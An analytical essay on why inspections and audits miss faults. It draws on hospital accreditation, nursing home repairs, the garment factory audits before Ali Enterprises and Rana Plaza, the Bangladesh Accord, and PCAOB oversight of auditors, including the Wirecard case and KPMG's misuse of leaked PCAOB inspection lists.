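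If the effect is real, inspectors who arrive unannounced see a hospital that is slightly safer than usual. English patients also rated hospitals as cleaner during inspection periods. Staff presumably behave as well for a state inspector as for a private one, so comparing the state's re-survey with the private inspection cannot detect faults that disappear whenever an inspector arrives. The lower death rate during inspections suggests that hospitals can give somewhat better care than they normally do, and that a visit every three years does not make them sustain it.

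Accreditation may still do patients some good. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 research review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five found none, and no study found harm overall. But the studies that linked accreditation to lower death rates examined only the Joint Commission's programme and a Danish one, and several of them compared hospitals that met the standards well with hospitals that met them poorly. A well-run hospital would probably meet the standards better and have a lower death rate even if accreditation had no effect.

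### From repeating inspections to watching them

CMS suspended the re-surveys during the pandemic and never resumed them. The 2026 rules replace them with government observers who will accompany the accreditor's inspectors. Commenters had complained that a second full inspection burdened hospitals and that there were too few state inspectors to do it, and CMS agreed that observation was better.

The new method uses the process disparity rate, which is the share of Medicare requirements that an accreditor should have checked during its inspections but that observers did not see it check. If it should have checked 100 and observers saw it check 75, the rate is 25%. The rate averaged 10% in 11 pilot inspections of hospitals in 2018 and 2019. That figure can't be compared with the old 42%, because the two rates measure different things. The new one measures whether the inspector examined each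 requirement, so an accreditor could check them all, miss every serious fault and still get a perfect score of zero.

Observing inspectors does help explain why they miss problems. In the pilot, some accreditors kept to a rigid timetable even when a problem needed more investigation. Some did not visit all of a hospital's outlying sites, or used yes-or-no checklists where state inspectors would have investigated further. Some appear to have accepted the staff's word that the hospital followed a rule without checking records or watching the work. In separate checks on accreditors that were applying for approval, CMS found that one allowed two days for any small rural hospital, regardless of what its inspectors found. These examples come from a regulator arguing for stricter rules, so they may not be typical, but a re-survey could not have revealed them.

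Inspectors who know a government observer is with them may also work more carefully than usual, as hospital staff seem to do. CMS worried that accreditors would send their best teams. It reports that this did not happen in the pilot, but an ordinary team could still make an extra effort. Observers can also point out mistakes on the spot, which is good for training but makes the inspection less typical. CMS told accreditors in advance which pilot inspections it would observe, because the two teams had to arrive together. The new rules require observers to come unannounced, but CMS says it may have to be flexible because inspection dates often change at the last minute.

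State agencies will still investigate complaints about accredited hospitals, but only when someone notices a problem and reports it. Without re-surveys, CMS will no longer have a representative sample for estimating how many serious faults accreditors miss. It could have kept a few re-surveys alongside the observers and divided the number of hospitals where accreditors missed serious faults by the number of hospitals that had them.

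### Secret reports

Patients generally cannot read an accreditor's report on their hospital. Federal law forbids CMS to release these reports, except for home health agencies and hospices or where a report relates to an enforcement action. In April 2017 CMS proposed requiring accreditors to post their inspection reports, with the hospitals' plans for correcting faults, on their own websites. CMS withdrew the proposal that August, saying it might look like an attempt to get around the law.

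The accreditors' reports were confidential, and the re-surveys suggest that accreditors still missed most of what the state found. Without further evidence, this makes it hard to accept the usual argument for secrecy, that hospitals are more open with an inspector whose report stays private. Publishing the reports would have let outsiders compare them with later complaints, lawsuits or state findings about the same hospital, but it might have given hospitals another reason to prefer an accreditor that writes little down.

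CMS has since released other information. In fiscal year 2019, it announced it would publish the results of complaint investigations at accredited facilities, a list naming facilities that break Medicare's rules and the accreditor of each, and performance data on the accreditors. From 2027, accreditors that score badly when observed must file a plan of correction that the public can read. One commenter objected that this would expose accreditors to lawsuits and might drive hospitals away from them.

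CMS does not routinely see the full inspection reports either. Its database records each inspection's date, its findings and their severity, but generally not the report itself. The draft rules of 2024 would have required accreditors to submit every report. CMS dropped that requirement, saying it was still working on the technical details, and will continue to ask for reports when it wants them.

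### Consulting for the hospitals they inspect

Some accreditors also sell advice to the hospitals they accredit. A hospital can pay for a mock inspection, with a written report, and then face the real inspection from the same organisation. The accreditor has a reason to be lenient with its consulting clients, because a bad result would suggest its advice was poor. It could also exaggerate faults to sell more advice.

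In 2018 CMS asked for views on whether accreditors' consulting services create a conflict of interest, and got 128 comments, split about evenly. Accreditors, and hospitals that buy the services, mostly saw no conflict. They said that the advice made care safer, that the income was small, and that firewalls kept the consultants apart from the inspectors. Many of them wrongly believed that CMS already had a firewall policy for accreditors. Most of the argument on both sides was about incentives, and CMS was still asking what information would prove or refute a link between consulting and lenient treatment.

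The draft rules of 2024 would have banned most paid consulting before a hospital's first accreditation inspection, in the 12 months before each later one, and in response to a complaint. When CMS (2026) announced the final rules, it described a narrower ban, which covers mock inspections before the first inspection and within 12 months of re-accreditation. The final rules also bar accreditors' staff from taking part in inspections of hospitals in which they or their close relatives have an interest. CMS (2026) also says that some accreditors had been telling hospitals the inspection date in advance, against its policy, and the rules now explicitly forbid this.

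Under another new rule, when CMS expels a hospital from Medicare for endangering patients, the accreditor will have to withdraw the hospital's accreditation within five business days of hearing from CMS. In 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on three accredited hospitals with severe safety problems. CMS had expelled two of them, but all three kept their accreditation and could go on advertising it. Expulsions are rare. CMS expelled 58 accredited facilities of all kinds between January 2015 and September 2023.

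The rules take effect on 16 June 2027, but hospitals will still choose their accreditor and pay its fees. CMS hopes more accreditors will enter the market for psychiatric hospitals, to give them a wider choice. Competition may improve the service, but it also makes it easier for hospitals to shop for a lenient accreditor unless CMS can tell which ones are lenient.

### Nursing home repairs confirmed on paper

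Medicare does not accept private accreditation for nursing homes, so state agencies inspect them all at least once every 15 months. The homes cannot choose a more lenient inspector, but many state agencies were weak at the last step of an audit, making sure that the home fixes the problems found.

After an inspection, a nursing home must submit a plan that explains how it has corrected each fault, or how it will and by what date. The state must then verify the correction before it certifies that the home complies. The Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services checked whether nine states had verified corrections, using a random sample of 100 faults per state from those the states found between 2012 and 2016. The results appear together in HHS OIG's *CMS Guidance to State Survey Agencies on Verifying Correction of Deficiencies* (2019).

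Two states had verified corrections properly. The other seven had no adequate evidence for 326 of their 700 sampled faults, or 47%.

| Seven states that fell short | Faults sampled | Without adequate evidence of correction | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Less serious faults | 490 | 294 | 60% |
| More serious faults | 210 | 32 | 15% |
| All faults | 700 | 326 | 47% |

The 47% figure excludes the two states that did well, and including them would lower it to about 36%. Neither figure is a national estimate, because the Inspector General looked at only nine states and took equal samples from large and small ones. Estimated rates of unverified correction in the other seven states ranged from 5% to 92%.

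When evidence is missing, the home may still have made the repair, and someone may have checked it. In three states, software problems caused some records to be lost or deleted. But the main cause was that six of the seven states had deliberately made it routine, for less serious faults, to accept a home's plan as confirmation that it now complied. Some of these plans described work that the home had not yet done.

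State officials had some grounds for thinking they could rely on a nursing home's correction plan alone. CMS's manual required them to verify corrections but did not include instructions for doing so for less serious faults, and two states pointed out that it did not specifically require any document beyond the plan. In 2013 CMS told the Inspector General that states must gather enough information to support a correction. By 2018 it said they could rely on the plan alone, although collecting evidence was best practice. The Inspector General disagreed, because the manual describes a plan as only the home's "allegation of compliance".

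"Less serious" covers faults that could cause real harm but have not yet done so. In one case, a nursing assistant physically restrained a resident against the rules. The home promised to dismiss the assistant and retrain the staff, but the state had no record of the dismissal and no sign-in sheets from the training. Copies of either would have been easy to obtain. For other faults, a repair invoice would be enough.

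Faults that had already harmed someone required a return visit, which probably explains why their record was so much better. Even so, staff at two field offices in one state said they accepted paper plans for some of these faults too. In another case, a home had given a diabetic resident too much medication, causing a life-threatening emergency. The state made its return visit but had nothing on file showing it had verified the correction.

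CMS accepted the Inspector General's recommendations, which included clearer guidance on what counts as verification. Publishing the status of each correction, as inspectors of clothing factories in Bangladesh have done with repairs, would also let residents and their families challenge false claims that a problem has been fixed. HHS OIG (2022), a later review of how CMS supervises the states, again cited the unverified corrections, along with evidence that several states fell far short of investigating serious nursing home complaints on time.

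## Clothing factories that passed audits before fatal disasters

Private auditors, rather than government inspectors, do most of the inspections at clothing factories in South Asia. They work on behalf of foreign brands and carry out "social audits", which check the workplace against local labour law and the brand's code of conduct. *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (Partners for Dignity & Rights, 2025) reports that auditing firms estimate the size of their industry at more than $300 million. A fire in Karachi in September 2012 and a building collapse in Dhaka in April 2013 together killed about 1,400 people, in buildings that social auditors had recently visited. The auditors in Karachi missed a hazard they were supposed to look for, and in Dhaka at least one buyer had ordered audits that didn't cover the building's structure.

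### Ali Enterprises

Ali Enterprises was a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, and its main customer was the German retailer KiK. In August 2012 two inspectors visited the factory to check whether it met SA8000, a standard for working conditions. The standard covers nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012, *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*). Social Accountability International, a non-profit in New York, runs the SA8000 system but leaves certification to other firms. According to its *Q & A* on the fire, the certifier was RINA, an Italian company, which issued the certificate on 20 August.

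The factory burned 22 days later, on 11 September. More than 250 workers died, many of them behind locked exits and barred windows. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) calls the exits and windows clear violations of the standard the factory had just passed.

The audit's scope included locked exits, so the failure came at a later step. Either the inspectors did not notice that the exits were locked, perhaps because managers had unlocked them for the visit, or they noticed and the factory got its certificate anyway. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) describes SA8000 certification as the result of an audit of a company's policies, procedures and documents. An inspector who spends most of a visit on paperwork is unlikely to find a locked exit.

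In September 2020 a Pakistani court treated the fire as arson. It sentenced two men to death and the factory's four gatekeepers to life in prison, while the owners received no sentence, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures*. A safety audit cannot prevent arson, but usable exits would probably have saved many of the workers.

The certificate may also have done harm. Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, argues that neither the owners nor KiK had a reason to improve a factory that RINA had certified as safe. After the fire, the owners' lawyer used the certificate in their defence, according to a press report archived by News Sniffer.

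### Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza was a building in Dhaka, Bangladesh, that housed five clothing factories. It collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing 1,138 people and injuring more than 2,000. Auditors from at least two large firms had worked there in the previous two years.

In June 2012 the Indian affiliate of TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, carried out a social audit of Phantom Apparel, which occupied one floor of Rana Plaza. The Daily Star's *Questions over German inspector's certification for Rana Plaza factory* reports that the client belonged to the Business Social Compliance Initiative, which monitors safety and working conditions at suppliers. Survivors and campaign groups later complained to the German office that handles disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to OECD Watch, they alleged that the auditors had missed labour violations and that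 their report had described the building's construction quality as good.

If the report did contain that phrase, it was worse than no comment, because a buyer could easily have taken it as an engineer's opinion. TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018) emphasises that the German office ruled out joint responsibility on the company's part. The office also called for talks on whether audit reports should be more open and whether factory owners should pay for audits, according to ECCHR's *German Ministry of Economic Affairs acknowledges need for reform of factory audits* (2018), a statement by one of the complainants.

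The other firm was Bureau Veritas, a French company. Loblaws, a Canadian retailer that bought clothes from factories in Rana Plaza, hired it in 2011 and 2012. Both times Loblaws chose a "basic social audit", which covered some workplace safety but not the building's structural integrity or compliance with building codes, according to *Das v George Weston*, BHR Law's summary of the lawsuit that followed. Loblaws' chairman later acknowledged that workers "were exposed to unacceptable risk".

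Victims and their families sued Loblaws and Bureau Veritas in Ontario and lost, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in December 2018. According to Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party*, the court reasoned that an auditor might owe a duty to the workers in a factory it inspects, but only for the things it has undertaken to inspect, and Bureau Veritas had not undertaken to inspect the structure. The ruling is unsurprising as contract law, but it allows a buyer to order a narrow audit and the auditor to use the narrow scope as a defence, and it leaves nobody responsible for the rest of the building.

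With zero coverage of structural faults, these audits could not have led to their repair, however skilled or honest the auditor was.

### How factories defeat a visit

Factories usually know when a social auditor is coming. Short and colleagues note that an announced audit gives several weeks of notice. This lets managers clear the aisles, send underage workers home for the day, coach the others on what to say about overtime, and prepare a second set of time sheets and payrolls that show legal hours and wages. Auditors also miss work that the factory has passed on to a subcontractor the buyer does not know about, because they have no reason to go there. Auditing firms know these methods and train their staff to detect manipulated payrolls.

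Judd and Kuruvilla, labour researchers at Cornell University, tried to estimate how often auditors receive bad information. They spent two years persuading brands, suppliers and other groups to share data, and signed non-disclosure agreements in return. In *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, published in The Conversation, they report that about 45% of 40,458 audits in 13 countries were based on false or unreliable information. The share was more than half in China and India, which accounted for 31,652 of the audits, so it was less than about 30% in the other 11 countries combined.

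Their article does not explain how they decided that an audit was unreliable, and the secrecy agreements make the figure hard for others to check. The companies that agreed to share data may not be typical. The exact number is therefore uncertain, but even half of it would be a serious problem for brands that choose suppliers by their audit results. The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones, so a brand that rewards good results will tend to reward factories that falsify their records.

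### Why some auditors report more than others

Judd and Kuruvilla also mention a supplier that the same firm audited more than once in the same period, with very different verdicts. Short and colleagues studied such differences using one of the world's biggest social auditing companies' records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as size and industry, would not skew the results. The auditing company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably did not routinely send certain kinds of auditor to the worst factories.

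An average audit reported 6.5 violations. The table shows how that number changed with the auditors and the payer.

| | Change in violations reported | Violations per audit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | −4% | −0.3 |
| Supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | −8% | −0.6 |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | +6% | +0.35 |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | +7% | almost +0.5 |
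| One more training course for the best-trained member | +2% | +0.14 |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each additional year added less. Based on the published coefficients, which are rounded, a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the firm reported roughly 20% more violations than a team whose longest-serving member had one. Postgraduate degrees made no clear difference. Unannounced audits found only 0.2 more violations than announced ones, which could be chance (p = 0.15).

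The effect of who pays looks small compared with the results from Gujarat, but the brands in this sample nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so factories that paid had little opportunity to shop for an auditor. The gap between male and female teams is harder to explain. Auditors told the researchers that most factory workers were women and talked more openly to other women. This is plausible, but the study could not test it.

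The researchers had no back-checks, so they could not tell which teams were right. A higher violation count probably means a more thorough audit, since auditors have few reasons to invent violations, but a locked exit adds no more to the count than an unmarked aisle. The health and safety part of the form had 28 yes-or-no items on emergency preparedness, fire safety, toilets and the work floor. None of those headings covers the strength of the building, so even the best-trained team could have completed the form at Rana Plaza without learning that the building might collapse.

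An inspector's results also depend on their schedule. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, studied thousands of food-safety inspections, including 5,328 that were an inspector's first of the day and 3,618 that were the second. Inspectors cited fewer violations with each visit of the day, and also when a visit was likely to run past their usual working hours. They cited more after inspecting a place that was in bad shape or getting worse.

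Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors' schedules could end many violations* (2018) reports an estimate that better schedules could prevent 19 million foodborne illnesses in the United States. That number is much less certain than the pattern in the citations, because it also depends on how many illnesses each extra citation prevents. Better scheduling is still worth trying because it costs little. An agency could send its inspectors to the riskiest places first thing in the morning.

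### The Bangladesh Accord

Better auditors would not have been enough at Rana Plaza. The agreement that followed, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, changed much more than who inspected factories. It was a legally binding five-year contract between clothing brands and trade unions, dated 13 May 2013, and its inspections covered fire safety, wiring and building structure.

The Bangladesh Accord (2013) was a contract that protected inspectors from people who might want milder reports. A committee appointed a chief inspector, who could not work for any company, union or factory. The committee could not interfere with the timing of inspections or the publication of reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. Anyone can still look up a factory's inspection report and repair plan online.

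Every repair had a deadline, and the Accord's engineers returned to check whether the factory had done the work properly and kept it up. According to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020), the brands had to help factories afford the repairs, through higher prices, cheap loans or direct payments, and had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. A factory that refused could therefore lose its orders from every brand in the agreement at once, whereas a factory that fails one brand's social audit may still sell to others.

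In the first round of inspections, the engineers found that 97% of factories lacked safe escape routes and 91% lacked adequate fire alarms, Just Style reported. The most common faults included lockable gates and goods stacked in front of exits. Many of these factories presumably supplied brands that already required social audits, so auditors had probably encountered some of the same gates.

Factories then repaired most of what the engineers had found, although the published rates do not all measure the same thing.

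| Date | Share of faults corrected | What the rate counts |
|---|---:|---|
| October 2017 | 81% | Faults from first inspections, including repairs that factories had only reported |
| March 2022 | 92% | Faults from first inspections |
| January 2023 | 91% | Faults from first inspections |
| June 2026 | 81% | Faults from all inspections, verified repairs only |
| June 2026 | 88% | Faults from all inspections, including repairs awaiting verification |

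The first row comes from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*, the second from International Accord (2023) and the third from The Daily Star's *10 years after Rana Plaza disaster*. The RMG Sustainability Council, which now carries out the inspections, published the 2026 figures in its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The method changed in January 2026, so the lower rate does not mean factories have undone their repairs.

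By June 2026 the inspectors had recorded 156,325 faults at the 1,773 factories then in the programme. They found 60,413 of these (39%) on visits after the first. Some of these later finds must have appeared after the first inspection, and the inspectors must have missed others then, but a single audit would have recorded none of them.

### Faults that stayed open

The overall rate of 81% hides large differences between types of repair, and it counts a loose wire the same as a missing sprinkler system. Inspectors had verified 92% of electrical repairs, but a much smaller share of repairs to the systems that detect and put out fires.

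| June 2026 | Faults | Repair verified | Verified or reported ready for checking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Escape routes | 25,559 | 75% | 89% |
| Fire alarms and detection | 3,324 | 55% | 66% |
| Sprinklers and other fire suppression | 2,896 | 52% | 63% |
| Structural strengthening | 12,428 | 74% | 79% |

Alarms were a known problem early on. In October 2017, only 31% of factories had a complete and fully tested alarm system, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update*. More than 13 years after Rana Plaza, inspectors still could not confirm that 45% of alarm faults had been repaired.

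The difference between the last two columns is the number of faults reported as fixed that nobody has checked yet. For escape routes, it is about 3,600. These faults particularly need a visit, because a manager can take a lock off a gate for the inspector and put it back the next day. Many American states accepted nursing homes' corrections on paper, and under that practice these faults would have been counted as closed.

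Factories' claims about boiler repairs can be misleading on their own. The council had inspected 3,128 boilers and recorded 23,871 faults. Factories had reported 73% of these as corrected or ready for checking, but inspectors had verified only 13%. Most of the difference is probably a backlog, because routine follow-up visits for boilers began only in June 2025. Inspectors have prioritized the most dangerous boilers. Of the 641 with critical faults, 51% had verified repairs and the other 49% had been shut down, some permanently.

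It is harder to show that the Accord saved lives than that it led to repairs. Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* reports that factory fires killed 414 Bangladeshi garment workers between 2006 and 2009, or about 100 a year. In the five years after Rana Plaza, safety failures killed about 40, or 8 a year, according to a Clean Clothes Campaign official. These counts come from different sources, there is no comparison group, and a separate programme of American brands was also inspecting factories in those years. Still, the many new fire doors, alarms and clear exits probably contributed to the fall in deaths.

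### Cost, scope and foreign buyers

Factory owners object most often to the cost. BenarNews' *Safety reforms in Bangladesh garment sector risk 'losing momentum'* quotes an exporter who put the cost of renovation at 6 million taka per factory, roughly $55,000, and complained that wages had risen while the price of clothes had not. (The article gives the dollar figure as $5,448, apparently a conversion error.) The duty to help pay was supposed to meet this objection, and it sometimes did. One supplier says in a testimonial on the Accord's website that it received 75% of the cost of a fire detection system as a grant and the rest as an interest-free loan from a buyer. This is a single testimonial chosen by the Accord, so it is weak evidence of how most factories fared.

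The Accord also covers only factories that its member brands list as suppliers. University of Essex's *After the Accord* (2025) warns that it leaves out subcontractors and small workshops, where conditions may well be worse. At least 16 people died in a more recent fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Mirpur, a district of Dhaka. International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026), published with several earlier statements, blames locked exits for those deaths and says that, to its knowledge, the Accord covered neither site. The Ashulia explosion killed at least nine people on 20 September 2026. Engineers suspect that a spark from a supply line near the factory's boundary ignited gas, next to an area where gas-powered vehicles were parked. If they are right, the danger was partly outside the building, and factory inspections normally concentrate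 on the building itself.

The programme depends on foreign brands continuing to buy and to insist on repairs, so a factory that sells only to other customers can ignore it. The method has spread to Pakistan, where a similar agreement began in 2023, more than ten years after the Ali Enterprises fire. Its engineers have found over 40,000 hazards at about 450 factories, an average of roughly 90 each, according to Textalks' *Pakistan accord marks 14 years since Baldia fire*.

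### The Accord's successor

In June 2020 a Bangladeshi organisation, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council (RSC), took over the inspections. Brands and unions had shared control of the Accord equally, but factory owners now also have a share and the unions' share has fallen to a third, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Memo on the RMG Sustainability Council*. Factory owners therefore have a say in how their own factories are inspected. The brands remain bound by a successor agreement, the International Accord, and its Bangladesh section, the Bangladesh Safety Agreement.

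In February 2025, three labour rights groups argued in Worker Rights Consortium's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* that the owners' power over the council was putting workers' lives at risk. All three are campaign groups with a long-standing stake in the original Accord. The repair figures can't confirm or refute their claim, because a lenient council could report good progress by lowering its standards for verifying repairs. It would be a much better test to have engineers from outside the council recheck a random sample of factories.

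A dispute over complaints shows the owners' resistance more clearly. Workers had filed more than 4,000 safety complaints through a confidential system that can reveal problems between inspections. In November 2025 the council planned to extend the system to wages, overtime pay and other labour issues. According to The Financial Express' *BGMEA, RSC at odds over expansion* (2025), the manufacturers' association told its members not to respond to requests about complaints outside health and safety. By February 2026 the extension was on hold.

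By September 2026, 300 brands had signed the International Accord, more than ever before, and 246 of them took part in its Bangladesh programme, according to Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands*. But hundreds of Bangladeshi factories still had hazards to repair, and the Bangladesh Safety Agreement expires on 31 December 2026. In late summer, brands and unions were still preparing to negotiate its renewal. If they fail to agree, inspectors may still find faults, but brands would no longer have the same contractual duty to drop a factory that refuses to repair them.

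## Auditors of company accounts and the secrecy of their inspection reports

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) rechecks the work of firms that audit listed companies' accounts, an outside check that Bangladesh's safety inspectors lack. It inspects several hundred of the firms' audits a year and publishes part of what it finds. By law, it must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret for a year, and permanently if the firm fixes the problem in that time.

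### What a financial audit promises

A company's managers draw up its accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether they are fair "in all material respects". An error is material if it is big enough to affect an investor's decisions. Auditors often start with a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit, so at a company that earns 200 million euros before tax, they might tolerate errors that add up to less than 10 million. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which means a high degree of confidence but no guarantee.

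Audits are much better at finding errors than fraud. One reason is that auditors rarely check every transaction. Suppose careless clerks have made mistakes in 500 of a company's 10,000 invoices. An auditor who checks 100 at random has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one mistake. If a manager has instead invented 20 very large sales, the same sample has only about an 18% chance of including any of them. Partly for this reason, auditors look at the biggest items separately. But a manager who invents a sale can also forge the contract behind it, whereas a clerk who makes an honest mistake does not prepare evidence to hide it.

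### Wirecard's missing 1.9 billion euros

In June 2020 Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted that 1.9 billion euros of its cash probably did not exist. That was nearly a quarter of its balance sheet, according to Accountancy Age's *EY’s Wirecard audit exposes potential fraud* (2020). EY, one of the Big Four accounting firms, had audited the company since 2010.

Wirecard said the money was in escrow accounts in Asia, where a trustee held it to cover the risks of doing business with merchants. The Irish Times (2023) reports that EY came close to uncovering the fraud in 2016, when a reply from the trustee, Citadelle, raised doubts about 150 million euros. Wirecard's head of accounting said the reply covered only "direct cash" and not "trustee cash", and that EY would surely get another confirmation. Citadelle sent Wirecard one the same day. A senior employee in Wirecard's finance department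 later told prosecutors they did not know what "direct cash" meant. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager, told a Munich court that in later years he had forged bank statements and confirmations in Citadelle's name.

From 2016 to 2018 EY did not ask OCBC Bank in Singapore whether it held the money Wirecard claimed to have there, according to PYMNTS's *EY Under Scrutiny Over Wirecard Accounting Practices*, which cites the Financial Times. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there, Fortune (2020) reports. Asking the bank was the simplest check, and doing so in 2016 would probably have exposed the fraud four years earlier.

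In 2019 Wirecard said that the money had moved to the Philippines, and EY saw account statements from there too. KPMG, another of the Big Four, could not confirm in a special audit that the money had ever existed. In June 2020 the two Philippine banks told EY that the account numbers "could not be assigned", according to Philstar (2020). Both banks said publicly that Wirecard was not a client.

The cash was one of the largest items in the accounts, and EY did examine it, so neither sampling nor materiality explains this failure. But EY's evidence came from the company and a trustee acting for the company, and forging a screenshot is much easier than getting a bank to confirm a false balance.

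### Enron and the creation of the PCAOB

The United States created the PCAOB after an earlier scandal at Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts in off-the-books partnerships and went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for the audit in 2000 and about $27 million for consulting and other work. Refusing to approve the accounts would have put about $52 million a year at risk, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

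Fees may not have been the only cause. Demetrios Logothetis, who became the PCAOB's chairman in 2026, drew on reporting from the time in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*. He said Andersen's leaders found it harder to enforce standards as its local offices became more independent and its partners' financial incentives grew stronger. Even when somebody at the firm knew the right accounting answer, the firm did not reliably follow it.

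Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created the PCAOB to inspect their audits. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the law left in place the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so its income does not depend on the audit firms it inspects. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, approves its budget. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

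### What PCAOB inspectors examine

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year, and firms with 100 or fewer listed clients at least once every three years. It chooses audits largely by risk and adds some at random (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). In 2025 it reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four. A firm learns which audits the PCAOB has chosen only shortly before the inspectors arrive, so it cannot improve those files in advance.

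Inspectors then read parts of the auditor's working papers, which record what the auditor checked and the evidence it found. They concentrate on the areas that matter most to the accounts. At Deloitte, for example, they looked at revenue in 51 of the 64 audits. Reading the papers is a weaker test than the back-checks in Gujarat, where college staff measured the pollution again. An inspector who read EY's Wirecard papers might have noticed that nobody had asked the bank, but would not have learned that the money was missing.

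The most important public findings are in Part I.A of the inspection report, which lists audits where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. The accounts in those audits may still be correct. Part II covers the firm's quality control, meaning how it trains and supervises staff, assigns work and checks its own audits. The public version usually leaves out any criticisms in Part II. PCAOB's *Report on 2015 Inspection of KPMG LLP* (2016), on the firm's British branch, has a notice on its cover that the law requires parts of the report to be omitted.

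### The 12-month secrecy rule

A firm has 12 months from the date of the report to deal with the PCAOB's criticisms of its quality control. The Board keeps them secret unless the firm fails to satisfy it by then. On 1 September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published previously secret parts of two old inspection reports because the firm inspected had not resolved some of the criticisms in time.

The rule gives a firm a reason to fix the problems inspectors find. If the criticisms were published immediately, the firm would suffer the same embarrassment whether or not it fixed the problems. Secrecy may also make inspectors more willing to write down a weakness they suspect but cannot yet prove. And a firm can discuss its problems more openly if it doesn't have to worry that competitors or opposing lawyers will read what it says.

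But for at least a year after a report is issued, investors cannot see weaknesses that may affect hundreds of audits, and the delay from the inspection itself is longer. The PCAOB's report on its 2025 inspection of EY is dated 22 July 2026, so it could not publish any unresolved criticisms in that report before July 2027. In October 2011 the PCAOB published criticisms of Deloitte's quality control from a 2007 inspection, the first time it had published such criticisms of a Big Four firm.

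Outsiders also have to trust the Board's judgement that a repair was good enough. If the Board accepts a weak repair, the public sees neither the repair nor the fault. The same problem arose when American states accepted nursing homes' repairs on paper. Accreditors' reports on hospitals also stay private, even if the hospital fixes nothing.

The rule lets an audit firm tell a client's audit committee, the board members who oversee the audit, about the secret criticisms it received. Committee chairs told the PCAOB in 2025 that they valued frank discussion of quality control findings, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. But the firm decides how much to tell the committee, and ordinary shareholders hear none of it.

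Research suggests that clients value the information in the hidden part of the report. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found little sign that companies used the public parts of the reports to judge an audit firm's quality. Nagy (2014), in *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation*, found that smaller firms lost market share after criticisms of their quality control became public. That supports the idea that firms fear publication. However, these firms had failed to fix their problems within a year, so some clients may have left for other reasons. Such a study also cannot show how well the other firms fixed their problems, because the criticisms of those firms remain secret.

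A fair compromise would be to publish all the criticisms after a few years, with a note on how the firm dealt with each one. Firms would still have their year to fix problems, and outsiders could eventually check the Board's judgement. Canada's audit regulator became more open in March 2026, when it began publishing inspection reports on individual firms (CPAB, 2026).

### How KPMG got the list of inspections

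In its 2013 inspection of KPMG, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 audits, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. KPMG made better results a priority and hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had helped inspect the firm. Sweet copied confidential files before leaving the PCAOB in 2015, including the list of KPMG audits it planned to inspect that year, the criteria for choosing them and the areas it would focus on, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019).

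The 2015 list was of limited use because KPMG had already locked the working papers of all but two of the audits against editing. The selection criteria were potentially more valuable because they could help the firm predict future choices. KPMG had hired a consultant to make such predictions, and Sweet passed on what the PCAOB looked for.

In March 2016 KPMG staff obtained the new list from inside the PCAOB. They used it to begin what prosecutors called a "stealth" programme to review the audits on it again, and gave the partners in charge of those audits a false explanation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Former PCAOB Inspections Leader And KPMG Executive Director Sentenced* that in some cases staff did audit work they should have done before KPMG signed its opinion. The SEC alleged in *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB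 Data* (2018) that they reviewed working papers for at least seven banks. KPMG's 2016 inspection results improved substantially.

KPMG staff got the list again in 2017. This time a partner who had been given early notice of an inspection reported it, and the firm began an investigation before anyone could change the papers. KPMG admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019).

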